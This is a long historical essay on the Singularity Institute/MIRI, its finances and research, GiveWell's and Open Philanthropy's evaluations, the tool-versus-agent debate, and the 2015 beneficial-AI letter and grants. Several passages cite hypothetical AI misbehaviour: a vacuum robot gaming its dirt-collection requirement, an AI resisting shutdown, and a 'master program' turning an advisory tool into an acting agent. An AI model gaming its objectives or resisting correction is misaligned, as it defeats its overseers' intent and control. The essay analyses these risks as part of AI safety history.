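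OpenCog was the nearest the institute came in these years to helping build a general AI. This open-source project began in July 2008 with support from the institute and a company called Novamente. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had become the institute's director of research in September 2007, led it. Google's summer programme for student programmers paid for eleven interns. OpenCog fitted the institute's 2007 purpose of "developing" an AI. But anyone could take the code, which was hard to reconcile with the fear of publishing useful knowledge that staff described to Karnofsky less than three years later. Goertzel worked on OpenCog at the institute until 2010. That October he published an essay called *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*.

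Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, known as the Sequences, first on *Overcoming Bias* and then on LessWrong, which he set up in February 2009. He finished the series that April. In February 2010 he began publishing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length work of fan fiction that teaches the same ideas.

The plan to make AI safer by promoting rationality worked in its first steps. According to Timelines Wiki, many visiting fellows first came across the institute through LessWrong, and at least four major donors in 2013 did so through the Harry Potter story. This is good evidence that the writing brought in people and money, but it doesn't show that those people made AI any safer.

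The visiting fellows programme began in 2009 and brought people to live and work with the staff for several weeks or months. In early 2011 the fellows were trying to model friendliness, revising a decision theory, and considering what the apparent absence of alien civilisations implies about humanity's chances of settling other stars. The programme cost about $15,000 a month, and staff told Karnofsky that the donations it brought in had almost covered its cost.

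*SIAI*, Reinhart's examination of the accounts, reproduces the institute's list of papers and talks from 2009. Four of the five papers were for conferences on computing and philosophy, and dealt with forecasting, arms control and the ethics of machines. The fifth, by Peter de Blanc, a visiting fellow, was a mathematical paper on whether an idealised AI's calculations of expected value give a definite answer. Four of the five talks took place at the institute's own Summit.

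In 2011 the institute ran two courses in rationality, a "minicamp" and a longer "boot camp". It planned for another organisation to take over such teaching so that it could concentrate on Friendly AI, and the Center for Applied Rationality did so in 2012. The two organisations stayed close, and in 2015 they ran a summer programme through which MIRI recruited several researchers.

### Income, spending and the share for research

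Large donors paid for most of this expansion. In 2007 Peter Thiel, Robert Zahra and Brian Cartmell together gave $323,000. Gross receipts reached $631,794 in 2009, but in November an intern, Amy Willey, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, nearly a fifth of that amount. The institute later made her its chief operating officer. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a digest of the tax returns, gives yearly figures from 2010:

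| Year | Income | Spending | Income from programmes | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $915,000 | $645,000 | $159,000 | $201,000 |
| 2011 | $946,000 | $956,000 | $282,000 | $321,000 |
| 2012 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 | $295,000 | $428,000 |
| 2013 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 | $1,000 | $301,000 |
| 2014 | $1,128,000 | $948,000 | $7,000 | $438,000 |

These totals do not separate research from outreach, but Karnofsky's notes make a rough estimate possible. The Summit was the institute's only source of programme income when Reinhart examined the accounts, and staff said it made a slight profit. It therefore cost a little under $159,000 in 2010. Subtracting that from total spending leaves about $486,000, close to the $500,000 a year that staff gave Karnofsky as their total expenses. The notes also record what people were doing and what they earned:

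| Use of money, early 2011 | Cost a year | Share of 2010 spending |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting fellows | $180,000 | 28% |
| Singularity Summit | $159,000 | 25% |
| Yudkowsky, writing two books on rationality | $80,000 | 12% |
| Michael Vassar, president, planning a panel of experts on topics such as nutrition | $60,000 | 9% |
| Amy Willey, running operations | $50,000 | 8% |
| Anna Salamon, taking the institute's ideas to academics | $36,000 | 6% |
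| Stipends for two researchers writing conference papers | $36,000 | 6% |

The institute spent less than half its money on the problem it considered decisive, by either of two estimates. If all the fellows' work and all of Salamon's counts as research, research took 39% of the money and outreach 37%. If half the fellows programme was recruitment, and Salamon's job was mainly to raise the institute's standing among academics, research took 20% and outreach 57%. These shares are approximate, because the salaries date from a few weeks after the end of the spending year and the fellows' total may already include the two stipends.

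Because researchers were paid little, the spending in the accounts understates how much time went into research. Several researchers received only room and board, or room and board plus $1,500 a month. Carl Shulman, who wrote or co-wrote three of the five papers on the 2009 list, is not among the four salaried employees in the notes.

Vassar's panel of experts had the weakest connection to the institute's purpose. He wanted well-known scientists to make sense of confusing research on popular subjects, which would show that some people are better than others at working out what is true. The institute hoped this would also demonstrate its own competence. A good review of the evidence on diet might have impressed outsiders, but it would not have helped anyone build a Friendly AI.

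### The sale of the Summit and the turn to mathematics

The organisation changed direction under Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. Vassar left in 2012 to start a medical advice company. In December 2012 Singularity University, which teaches courses on emerging technology, announced that it was buying the Summit.

The institute had planned only sixteen months earlier to expand the Summit abroad. The conference paid for itself and publicised the institute's message, but it took up staff time and covered every kind of future technology. ProPublica's digest lists no income from asset sales in 2010 or 2011, then $332,000 in 2012 and $366,000 in 2013. It does not identify the assets, but the Summit was probably the main one. Programme income fell almost to nothing, which left the institute more dependent on gifts.

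Total spending also fell by $612,000 in 2013, about twice what the institute's programmes had earned in 2012. Giving up a conference that roughly broke even can't explain all of that fall. The Center for Applied Rationality had also taken over the teaching, and spending on pay fell by $127,000. In the year the institute put the word "ensure" in its formal statement of purpose, it spent 41% of its income and saved the rest.

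The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. According to Timelines Wiki, the new name marked its narrower focus and a move away from general talk about the Singularity. The old name would also have invited confusion with Singularity University, the new owner of the Singularity Summit. MIRI put the new name into some of its older pages, so an appeal from late 2011, which called the previous eighteen months the institute's "biggest ever", now carries a name adopted more than a year later.

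In April 2013, MIRI published a new strategy that favoured the mathematics of Friendly AI over outreach. It had held its first workshop on logic, probability and reflection (a system's reasoning about itself) in November 2012, and it held the seventh in May 2014.

The main question, which staff had put to Karnofsky in 2011, was how a program can keep the same overall goal while repeatedly rewriting its own code. Suppose an AI will hand control to an improved version of itself only if it can prove that the new version reasons soundly. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If the AI reasons within such a system, it cannot prove that a successor using the same system is sound. It can approve only successors that use weaker systems, so a chain of them would lose reasoning power at every step. Probability offered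 a possible solution, because an AI might be able to trust its successor without complete proof.

This work addressed the institute's stated purpose much more directly than a conference did. It was based on the 2010 picture of an AI that consciously redesigns itself and can prove things about its own code, so the results might not apply if the first powerful AIs worked differently.

In its review of 2014, MIRI reported that its outreach had "declined this year in favor of increased focus on our technical research". It still published 54 interviews with experts, 15 strategic analyses and five papers or chapters on AI strategy, but halfway through the year it gave the interviews a lower priority because it was learning less from them. Pay rose from 33% of spending in 2012 to 46% in 2014, which is consistent with a shift from holding conferences to employing researchers.

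A later version of MIRI's mission suited its mathematicians better than the word "ensure" did. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the aim as producing "formal tools" for designing and analysing general-purpose AI, so that it would be safer and more reliable once somebody built it. MIRI would supply tools to whoever built the AI, which was a more modest aim that it could achieve by its own efforts.

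MIRI's spending grew from under $1 million in 2014 to $7.7 million in 2020. Staff had once thought a project to build Friendly AI might cost "several million dollars" a year. MIRI was now spending that much but was still working on the groundwork. It had expressed worry about publication in 2011, and from 2018 it kept much of its research private by default, so outsiders can't see much of what its researchers found in those years.

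### MIRI's purpose after 2024

In 2024 MIRI turned from the mathematics of safe AI to government policy. Its leaders believed by then that companies were getting close to superintelligence and that nobody knew how to make it safe. MIRI set up a technical governance team to study the practical questions behind regulation, and in June the researchers working on the theory of AI agents left to continue independently.

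MIRI's *Form 990* (2025), its return for 2024, describes research "in service of AI governance goals". One of the year's publications was about ways to verify international agreements on AI development. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues had argued that AI's benefits and competitive advantages would make a restrictive global treaty "very difficult to enforce", and had given this as a reason to work on Friendly AI instead. By 2024 the obstacle remained, but MIRI was working on enforcement because Friendly AI now looked like a worse option to them than it had in 2010.

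Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book in September 2025. Its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence made with present methods, and it makes no exception for MIRI. MIRI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 show how the priorities changed:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $3.2 million (50%) | $1.8 million (23%) |
| Outreach | $1.8 million (27%) | $3.8 million (50%) |
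| Management and fundraising | $1.5 million (23%) | $2.1 million (27%) |

The division depends partly on management's estimates of how staff spent their time, but the change is too large to come from that alone. Spending on advertising rose from $250 to $350,309. Book sales and royalties brought in $377,593, slightly more than the advertising cost but only a tenth of what MIRI spent on outreach. Outreach had been a way of finding people to do research in 2011, but by 2025 MIRI wanted to persuade the public and governments directly and used its research to support that effort.

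MIRI paid for much of this with money it had raised before it turned to policy. It received $25.8 million in gifts in 2021, mostly from people who had grown rich on the cryptocurrency Ethereum. From 2022 to 2024 it took in $5.3 million and spent $18.7 million. Its reserves let it change direction without first having to convince new donors.

In 2026, MIRI's stated goal is to ensure that "smarter-than-human artificially intelligent systems have a positive impact". In November 2024, its statement of this goal also had a second sentence, since removed, which called it "imperative" to work towards a theory of extremely reliable designs for AI agents. The notes to MIRI's 2025 accounts still say that it pursues its objective by studying "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior".

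MIRI has kept the word "ensure" through several quite different ideas of what to do. In 2011 staff took it to mean getting Friendly AI built first. MIRI now wants everyone to stop trying to build smarter-than-human AI, which also fits the word if stopping gives people time to learn how to build it safely. Because the stated purpose fits both racing and stopping, a donor can learn very little from it about how MIRI will spend a gift.

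The option to build survives only in MIRI's stated purposes. The return that an officer signed in November 2025, two months after the book came out, still states that one of MIRI's charitable purposes is to "as necessary, implement a smarter-than-human intelligence". The same passage refers to advising "leasers" instead of "leaders", so it is unlikely that anyone had recently read it carefully. All of MIRI's programme spending for 2024 went to policy research and outreach, the only two programmes it reported.

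## Whether the work served the goal

Donors to the Singularity Institute might have had to wait decades to see whether its work made superintelligence safer. Supporters repeatedly asked GiveWell, an outside evaluator, to judge the work, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky spent years on the question. Until then, GiveWell had concentrated on fields such as international aid, where an evaluator can check whether people are healthier or richer.

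### The first exchanges

In *Singularity Summit*, a GiveWell blog post from June 2010, Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. He still thought the institute was a poor choice for donors. In the comments, he explained that the case for such charities seemed to sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposals or the people involved. He trusted projects more if they expected some tangible result fairly soon, because people could then see if they were wrong.

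He also worried about "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems worth paying for. A reader, Nick Beckstead, replied that small chances can still be worth taking. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 70 million living people on average, so even a one-in-ten-million chance of achieving that would save seven lives on average.

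Karnofsky answered that he did not object to small probabilities as such. He would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, which is one death on average, if he trusted the figures. Beckstead then argued that people can be sure a probability exceeds some low limit without knowing the probability itself. Karnofsky replied that he could not put the institute's chance of success above any limit, however low. Beckstead's arithmetic addresses the worry about small probabilities, but someone still had to show that the institute's chance of success was at least one in ten million.

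In February 2011 the institute's staff told Karnofsky that they did not rely on minute probabilities either, and that they had no immediate plans for more money. He agreed that a badly designed AI could end humanity, but was "a pretty long way from sold" on the team and its approach. He wanted to see it succeed at something that many others had tried and failed to do, and suggested a commercial product in speech recognition or translation. The staff said that they had often changed direction, for example by abandoning the Flare programming language. They cited Jaan Tallinn as evidence of outside support. He was a donor who had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and found none. Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might bring him closer to their view.

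Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the phone call and the six weeks of emails that followed. Tallinn thought that asking for commercial products was like demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also be useful for something else. He put the chance of people dying in an AI disaster above 10%, and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic and was also on the call, replied that there might be no bomb, or one so unlike what they imagined that their attempts to defuse it would set it off.

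### The danger and the theory

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections in a LessWrong essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. They concern whether superintelligence was dangerous, whether a theory of Friendly AI would make it less dangerous, and whether this organisation was fit to develop such a theory.

He largely accepted the danger. He raised some familiar doubts, such as whether a powerful AI would rather bargain with people than kill them, but said he would find the institute's case strong if these were the only objections. But he rejected its picture of a sudden jump to general AI. Specialised programs were already overtaking people in one field after another, and he expected them to transform the world, including research on AI safety, before anyone built a general AI. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unFriendly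 goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Muehlhauser, by then running the institute, replied that the danger did not depend on a sudden jump. He argued that machines would eventually do most work, that they would not necessarily do what people wanted, and that starting research early could improve the odds. This argument is stronger because it assumes less, but it supports AI safety research in general, and Karnofsky was questioning one particular kind.

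He asked readers to imagine that the institute had built a superintelligence and had an apparently airtight argument that its goals were Friendly, which 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked. He still thought the chance of catastrophe was over 90%. The programmers might have chosen the wrong values, or expressed the right ones wrongly in mathematics, or given the AI a faulty model of the world. Cryptographers had kept finding mistakes of this sort in their security proofs after decades of practice. Switching the machine on would mean "placing the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory" that nobody had tested.

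Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought a proof guaranteed safety. He argued that a design was sure to fail without a proof that the AI's goals would survive its changes to itself, and that such a proof gave it a chance. He asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful experts would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so. Karnofsky had admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Karnofsky's point about testing was stronger, because the institute's own reasoning implied that a small error could be fatal and that nobody would get a second try.

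Muehlhauser took this objection to mean that the theory could reduce the risk but not eliminate it, which the institute had always accepted. The objection would count against the work only if there was a safer way to build AI, and Karnofsky believed there was.

### An AI that only advises

Karnofsky had developed the idea in his emails to Tallinn, where he called it a "Google Maps AGI". Google Maps compares many routes, scores them and displays the best, but does not drive the car. In the same way, a general AI could work out what its user wanted, predict the result of every possible action, score each result and report the best action with an explanation. In the essay, Karnofsky called such a program a "tool". An "agent" would make the same calculation and then carry out the best action itself.

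Karnofsky argued that a tool has no reason to deceive anyone because it has no goal to pursue in the world. Programmers could leave out the instruction to act, as they did in nearly all existing software. They could also use a tool to study Friendliness, which might quickly make the institute's earlier work obsolete. He therefore thought the institute, by encouraging people to build agents, was more likely to increase the risk of extinction than to reduce it, although it would most probably have no effect.

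Tallinn had objected that anyone could turn the tool into an agent by adding a simple "master" program that repeatedly queried it for the next action and carried that action out. The program could, for example, query it for the data to send over the Internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. Rival teams would be under pressure to do this, because waiting for a human wastes time. Karnofsky replied that people would not connect an AI to the world until they were very confident that it was safe, and that anyone reckless enough to do it sooner would ignore Friendliness theory as well. By the end, Tallinn put the chance of events unfolding as Karnofsky expected below 10%, and probably below 1%.

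Yudkowsky thought that the word "tool" made a hard problem sound easy. No program can examine every possible action, so it needs some method of finding promising ones, and that method affects what it recommends. People may also be unable to check the recommendation. For example, nobody can tell just by reading a DNA sequence whether it will produce a cure for cancer. Asking only for accurate predictions doesn't help much either. A patient who wants to get rid of a disease cheaply might be told that he is certain to die, and kill himself as a result, which would make the prediction correct without any spending on treatment.

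Yudkowsky also pointed out that plenty of software acts without asking anyone, including car stability controls and programs that trade shares in microseconds. He argued that judging whether a tool was safe would take the same skills as designing a Friendly agent. In a comment under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he accepted that tools might be somewhat safer, but thought getting the mathematics right would not be much easier.

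Karnofsky was right that tools would come before agents. The early chatbots answered questions and left people to act on the answers. Developers then turned the same models into agents by adding a loop, very like Tallinn's master program, that gets the next step from the model and carries it out. Karnofsky had expected developers to wait until they were confident that agents were safe, but commercial pressure led them to build agents long before anyone had that confidence. Yudkowsky was also right that an AI that only gives answers can be very hard to understand. This does not vindicate the institute's theory, however, because developers have not used it to make their agents safe.

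### Was the institute fit for the work?

Karnofsky's criticisms of the organisation were easier to check. He thought it had too few impressive supporters who endorsed its actual arguments. Among its supporters, Peter Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Ray Kurzweil seemed to trust transparency and strong institutions to keep AI safe. Karnofsky also objected that the staff believed they were unusually rational but had no outstanding achievements to show for it. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning, but said they no more proved skill at reasoning than good essays about basketball prove that their author can play. The staff seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of Friendliness. The theft of 2009 had cost the institute 22% of that year's budget, and he considered it a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

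He concluded that donors who cared about extinction should put their money in a fund for later use, because withholding it from the institute would probably help the institute's mission more than donating it.

Muehlhauser read a draft and agreed with many of the complaints, especially those about past competence. In another comment he wrote that the institute had gone eleven years without a proper donor database, expense tracking or basic management, all of which he had found in a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He said the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying", and that lack of money was not the main reason. Yudkowsky wrote, "I didn't have the ability to run this organization," and said he had known this and hoped to find others who could. Another reader, who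 had watched several small charities become professional organisations, thought such delays were common.

Muehlhauser had started on these problems before he saw Karnofsky's essay, so the criticism confirmed the need for reform more than it caused the reform. The institute had combined its bank accounts and had three or four people check them regularly. In the discussion under *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser said he was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit the books. The board had reported the theft knowing that donors might punish the institute, partly because thieves often move from one charity to the next when nobody reports them.

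Muehlhauser defended the time spent on conferences and blogs by arguing that a research team would need far more money and some exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute could find neither without first building a movement. Karnofsky replied that this made the institute harder to assess. Donors could compare its results with the task if its mission was to build a Friendly AI or to develop a theory for others to use. But if the mission was to reduce the risk from AI in any way that worked, almost any activity might count, so donors would need much stronger evidence that the people in charge were exceptional.

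The institute's turn to mathematics in 2013 gave it a narrower task. MIRI (2014) published a conversation from October 2013 in which Karnofsky asked whether the research would help either a future MIRI team or other developers. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing results to an ordinary AI project thirty years later, because he thought its builders would have to design for safety from the start. Muehlhauser said the easiest route to general AI was probably a messy combination of machine-learning methods. If both were right, MIRI's results would help only a project willing to take a harder route than its competitors. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who advised Karnofsky, thought more technical work might allow developers to add safety later, but doubted that mathematicians were the best people to do that work.

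### The review of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, a funder that had grown out of GiveWell. Beckstead, the reader who had argued with him in 2010, now worked there and led a review of MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five notable results from the previous eighteen months, preferably by newer staff, to judge what another recruit might add. Four of the results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove, such as a claim about a very distant digit of pi. The fifth was about programs that reason about programs like themselves.

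Each of the four written papers was read by two of four technical advisers (Steinhardt, Amodei, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah). Open Philanthropy also commissioned anonymous reviews from seven professors and a graduate student. One result, on "logical induction", was not yet written up, so MIRI presented it in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand how the research could make AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare impressions.

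Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", but the outside reviewer of the paper on programs that reason about themselves thought few computer scientists could have written it. Opinions of another paper varied widely. The advisers compared five results, taken together, to what a bright graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, but the comparison does not measure everything the money bought, because it covers only those five results, which were chosen to favour new staff.

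They disagreed more about whether the research mattered. Some thought a version of it could be very valuable. Christiano, who had thought about such problems the longest and had collaborated with MIRI, was the most optimistic. But there was a strong consensus that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within twenty years. Developers built today's leading models with deep learning, so this judgement has held up well.

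The judgement about progress is weaker evidence, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made any. Suppose they would be unimpressed 80% of the time if MIRI had made real progress, and 90% of the time if it had not. A poor review would then lower the chance of real progress only from 50% to 47%. MIRI stood to benefit from this prediction, but the prediction may still have been right, since few people knew the subject.

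Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant despite its doubts about the research, because its staff thought those doubts might be wrong and wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field. They also wanted to recognise that MIRI had been writing in depth about how to give an AI the right values since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. But they believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream researchers dismiss the problem or avoid working on it.

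In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected to stop renewing its grant to MIRI within two or three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. But in 2017 it promised MIRI $3.75 million over three years, partly because a leading machine-learning researcher had praised the finished paper on logical induction. It gave another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, each over two years. By 2020 MIRI was keeping much of its research private, so outsiders could see less of its work when it received the largest grant than they could in 2016.

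### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky had taken the danger seriously since 2010, and over the next few years he came much closer to the institute's view of it. But he did not adopt all of its ideas. In a January 2014 conversation, he said that people should be interested in global catastrophic risks rather than existential ones (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014).

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) says it is plausible that people could lose control of an advanced AI, and that the stakes justify preparing for this. GiveWell's staff had contacted senior computer scientists and attended a conference to look for good arguments against preparing, but found those they heard largely unconvincing. They still thought that AI tools might come before AI agents. They also considered governments' misuse of AI potentially as serious as losing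 control of it, and noted that MIRI and FHI had paid misuse less attention.

GiveWell had also changed how it interpreted the silence of experts. In 2011 Karnofsky had doubted the institute partly because people who should have been able to judge its arguments mostly ignored them. By 2015 many prominent researchers had signed an open letter on making AI safe and beneficial, but GiveWell was unsure how many of them were worried about losing control of AI. It saw reason for concern whether they were worried or had signed without thinking about it, since in the second case the people best placed to examine the danger were not doing so. This is reasonable if nobody is studying a problem, but it means that expert opinion could hardly have reassured GiveWell unless the experts had studied the danger and explained why they were not worried.

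Open Philanthropy says that informal conversations with MIRI contributed to its decision to make AI risk one of its main areas of work. That influence may have done more for MIRI's goal than the five results combined, but a review of papers could not have measured it. Karnofsky could not have counted it in 2012 because he was the person being persuaded. Whether it made AI safer depends on what Open Philanthropy's money went on to achieve.

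A reviewer can test particular steps toward a distant goal. Karnofsky could see in 2012 that the institute's accounts were in poor order, and the advisers could see in 2016 that its mathematics did not suit the kind of AI that companies were starting to build. They could not observe how much either fault changed the chance of a good outcome. The few people able to judge the work also usually had ties to it. Christiano had worked with MIRI, Dewey had come from FHI, and by 2015 Muehlhauser was an analyst at GiveWell.

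## Beneficial AI as the goal of later organisations

While GiveWell and MIRI argued over the theory of Friendly AI, newer organisations described their goals in words that far more people could accept. In 2012 Huw Price, Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn announced the project that became CSER. In their founding text, which survives in The Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk*, they wrote that they wanted to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources", and some of the university's reputation, to the task of "ensuring that our own species has a long-term future".

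They used the same ambitious verb as MIRI, but promised only to direct some of a university's effort towards the task. Their concern with "our own species" is also narrower than Bostrom's idea of existential risk, which includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential. A peaceful world that never built a superintelligence would satisfy the Cambridge goal, so the charge that talk of existential risk disguises a posthuman ambition hardly applies to it.

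CSER treated AI as one danger among several. The South China Morning Post's report on the founders' first public lecture gave two examples of what worried them: supercomputers that destroy their makers, and a man-made virus that wipes out life on Earth. Rees said the main threats to human existence "now come from people, not from nature". The founders had announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding, and its organisers spent most of the next year setting it up.

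In January 2015 FLI called itself a "volunteer-run research and outreach organization" working to "mitigate existential risks facing humanity", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising*. But its best-known early project dealt only with AI, and FLI described it differently. FLI held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January. Musk and Tallinn attended, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. On 11 January, as Galef (2015) announced in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, FLI released a letter calling for research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial".

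According to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the first signatories included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. FLI's website now shows 11,251 signatures.

### What "robust" and "beneficial" meant

The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), summed up the signatories' aim in one clause: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". A longer document with the same title, by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), explained that "beneficial" meant beneficial to society and "robust" meant that "the benefits are guaranteed". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and Daniel Dewey was at FHI.

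They divided the work on robustness into four parts:

- Verification is proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- Validity is making sure that a system which meets those requirements does nothing unwanted.
- Security is preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control is keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

A proof about an AI has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". The AI can still do harm if φ is false in the real world or if ψ was the wrong requirement. Russell and colleagues gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is required to pick up as much dirt as possible, when the requirement should have been a clean floor. The robot can pick up more dirt by repeatedly dumping what it has collected and cleaning it up again.

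They accepted that nobody can prove a requirement is the right one, because nobody has defined "beneficial" formally. This is hard to reconcile with their definition of "robust". Engineers might one day be able to guarantee that an AI meets its specification, but not that the AI is beneficial.

The letter also left open who "we" are. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI was supposed to refuse a harmful request even from its own programmers, but an AI that does what "we" want might be a weapon that reliably hits its owner's targets. The word "beneficial" rules this out only if people agree on what benefits society, and the signatories did not have to agree on that to sign.

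### Three goals, and who could share them

The three goals asked supporters to accept quite different things and called for different work:

| Goal | What a supporter had to accept | Work it called for |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly AI | A self-improving AI may decide humanity's fate, and its goals will determine how | A theory of benevolent, stable goals, and eventually an AI built on it |
| Reducing existential risk | Some dangers could end humanity's future or permanently ruin it | Research on many dangers, including AI and engineered diseases |
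| Beneficial AI | AI will affect society more and more, and should do what people want | Economics, law, ethics and computer science |

People who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could sign the 2015 letter because they wanted safer cars, though they could not seriously support Friendly AI. The first half of the research priorities covered unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and legal liability. Russell and colleagues wrote that if driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual deaths on American roads, the cars' makers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits".

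The second half covered much of what MIRI and FHI had been studying. It discussed how Gödel's results make it hard to prove that a self-modifying AI's successors are sound, how an AI could learn human values, how to keep it from resisting shutdown, and how to build "containers" for systems that might misbehave. Russell and colleagues cited several of MIRI's technical reports, and they presented MIRI's problems as part of the same field as driverless cars, which had their own section in the document.

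They compared the research to home insurance, which people buy even though their house probably won't burn down, so their case did not depend on superintelligence being likely. They also warned against confident dismissals, recalling that the physicist Ernest Rutherford had called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933. In the journal version, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) added that Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later.

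This argument does not rely on Bostrom's enormous numbers of future people, but it leaves out the chance that research will fail to prevent the disaster. An insurer, by contrast, has to pay if the house burns down. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening. Full insurance against it would be worth about $1 billion, but research with a 1% chance of preventing it would be worth only about $10 million. Much of Karnofsky's criticism of MIRI had been about whether its research would help, which the comparison with insurance does not address.

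### How the new texts described machines overtaking people

The Singularity Institute had told the public about minds a million times faster than people's and a future nobody could predict. The signatories of the 2015 letter wrote instead about what people might achieve when AI's tools had "magnified" their intelligence. In the future they described, people still use the machines and keep control of them.

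Russell and colleagues went further and described a long-term goal of systems that "surpass human performance in most cognitive tasks". OpenAI's founders wrote in December 2015 that, in the extreme case, AI might "reach human performance on virtually every intellectual task". None of these texts gave a date or a doubling time.

Measuring AI by tasks is practical because researchers can test whether a machine does a particular job better than a person, whereas they could not test how close a Singularity was. But designing AI is itself a cognitive task, so a machine that outperformed people at most cognitive tasks could probably help design its successor. This is the first step of Good's 1965 argument, which the letter did not take any further.

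Russell and colleagues raised the intelligence explosion just before their conclusion, mostly by quoting other people. In 2009, a panel set up by AAAI, the main American professional society for AI, had reported "overall skepticism" about an explosion but thought more research would be valuable. A Stanford study had asked whether superintelligences might one day threaten humanity. Quoting these respectable bodies let Russell and colleagues recommend research on the subject without saying how likely they thought an explosion was.

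### The grants of 2015

Four days after the letter came out, Musk gave FLI $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important". Musk evidently read the letter as being about safety, though it does not contain the word. CSER (2015), which had helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, reported that most of the money would go to technical research on AI and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

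FLI received almost 300 proposals. In July, Tegmark (*And the winners are…*, 2015) announced that reviewers had recommended 37 teams, about one in eight, for a total of about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, which leaves roughly $5.8 million from Musk. The programme would spend about $2.3 million a year, nearly two and a half times what MIRI spent in 2014.

The largest grant, $1.5 million, was more than a fifth of the programme's funding. It went to a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre run by FHI and CSER, both of which were set up because of concern about existential risk. The University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) that the money would make FHI the world's largest institute working on responses to smarter-than-human machines.

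The other 36 projects averaged about $153,000. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, one received $136,000 to study how people could keep "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) described others that aimed to teach AI what people prefer or to build systems that could explain their decisions. AI Impacts, the group that had compared brains with supercomputers, received $49,310. Grace (2015) calculated in *New funding for AI Impacts* that this and a small grant from FHI would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

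The grants followed the wide definition of beneficial AI fairly closely. A programme devoted to Friendly AI would have had little reason to pay for research on today's weapons, and few university departments would have applied to it. The grants also paid for a good deal of work on the older question of superintelligence, under the name of beneficial AI. Open Philanthropy describes the subject of the same call for proposals both as "keeping artificial intelligence robust and beneficial" and as "artificial intelligence risk reduction".

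### OpenAI goes back to building

The researchers and investors who announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015 planned to build AI themselves. Musk and Sam Altman were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the January letter as a Google researcher, became research director. Donors including Musk and the Singularity Institute's old backer Peter Thiel committed $1 billion, although OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years.

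OpenAI was then a non-profit, and its goal was to "advance digital intelligence" in whatever way seemed most likely to help everyone, without having to make money for investors. Its founders thought human-level AI could do immense good or damage, and that nobody could predict when it would arrive. They wrote that when it did, there should be "a leading research institution" able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests, and they hoped OpenAI would become it.

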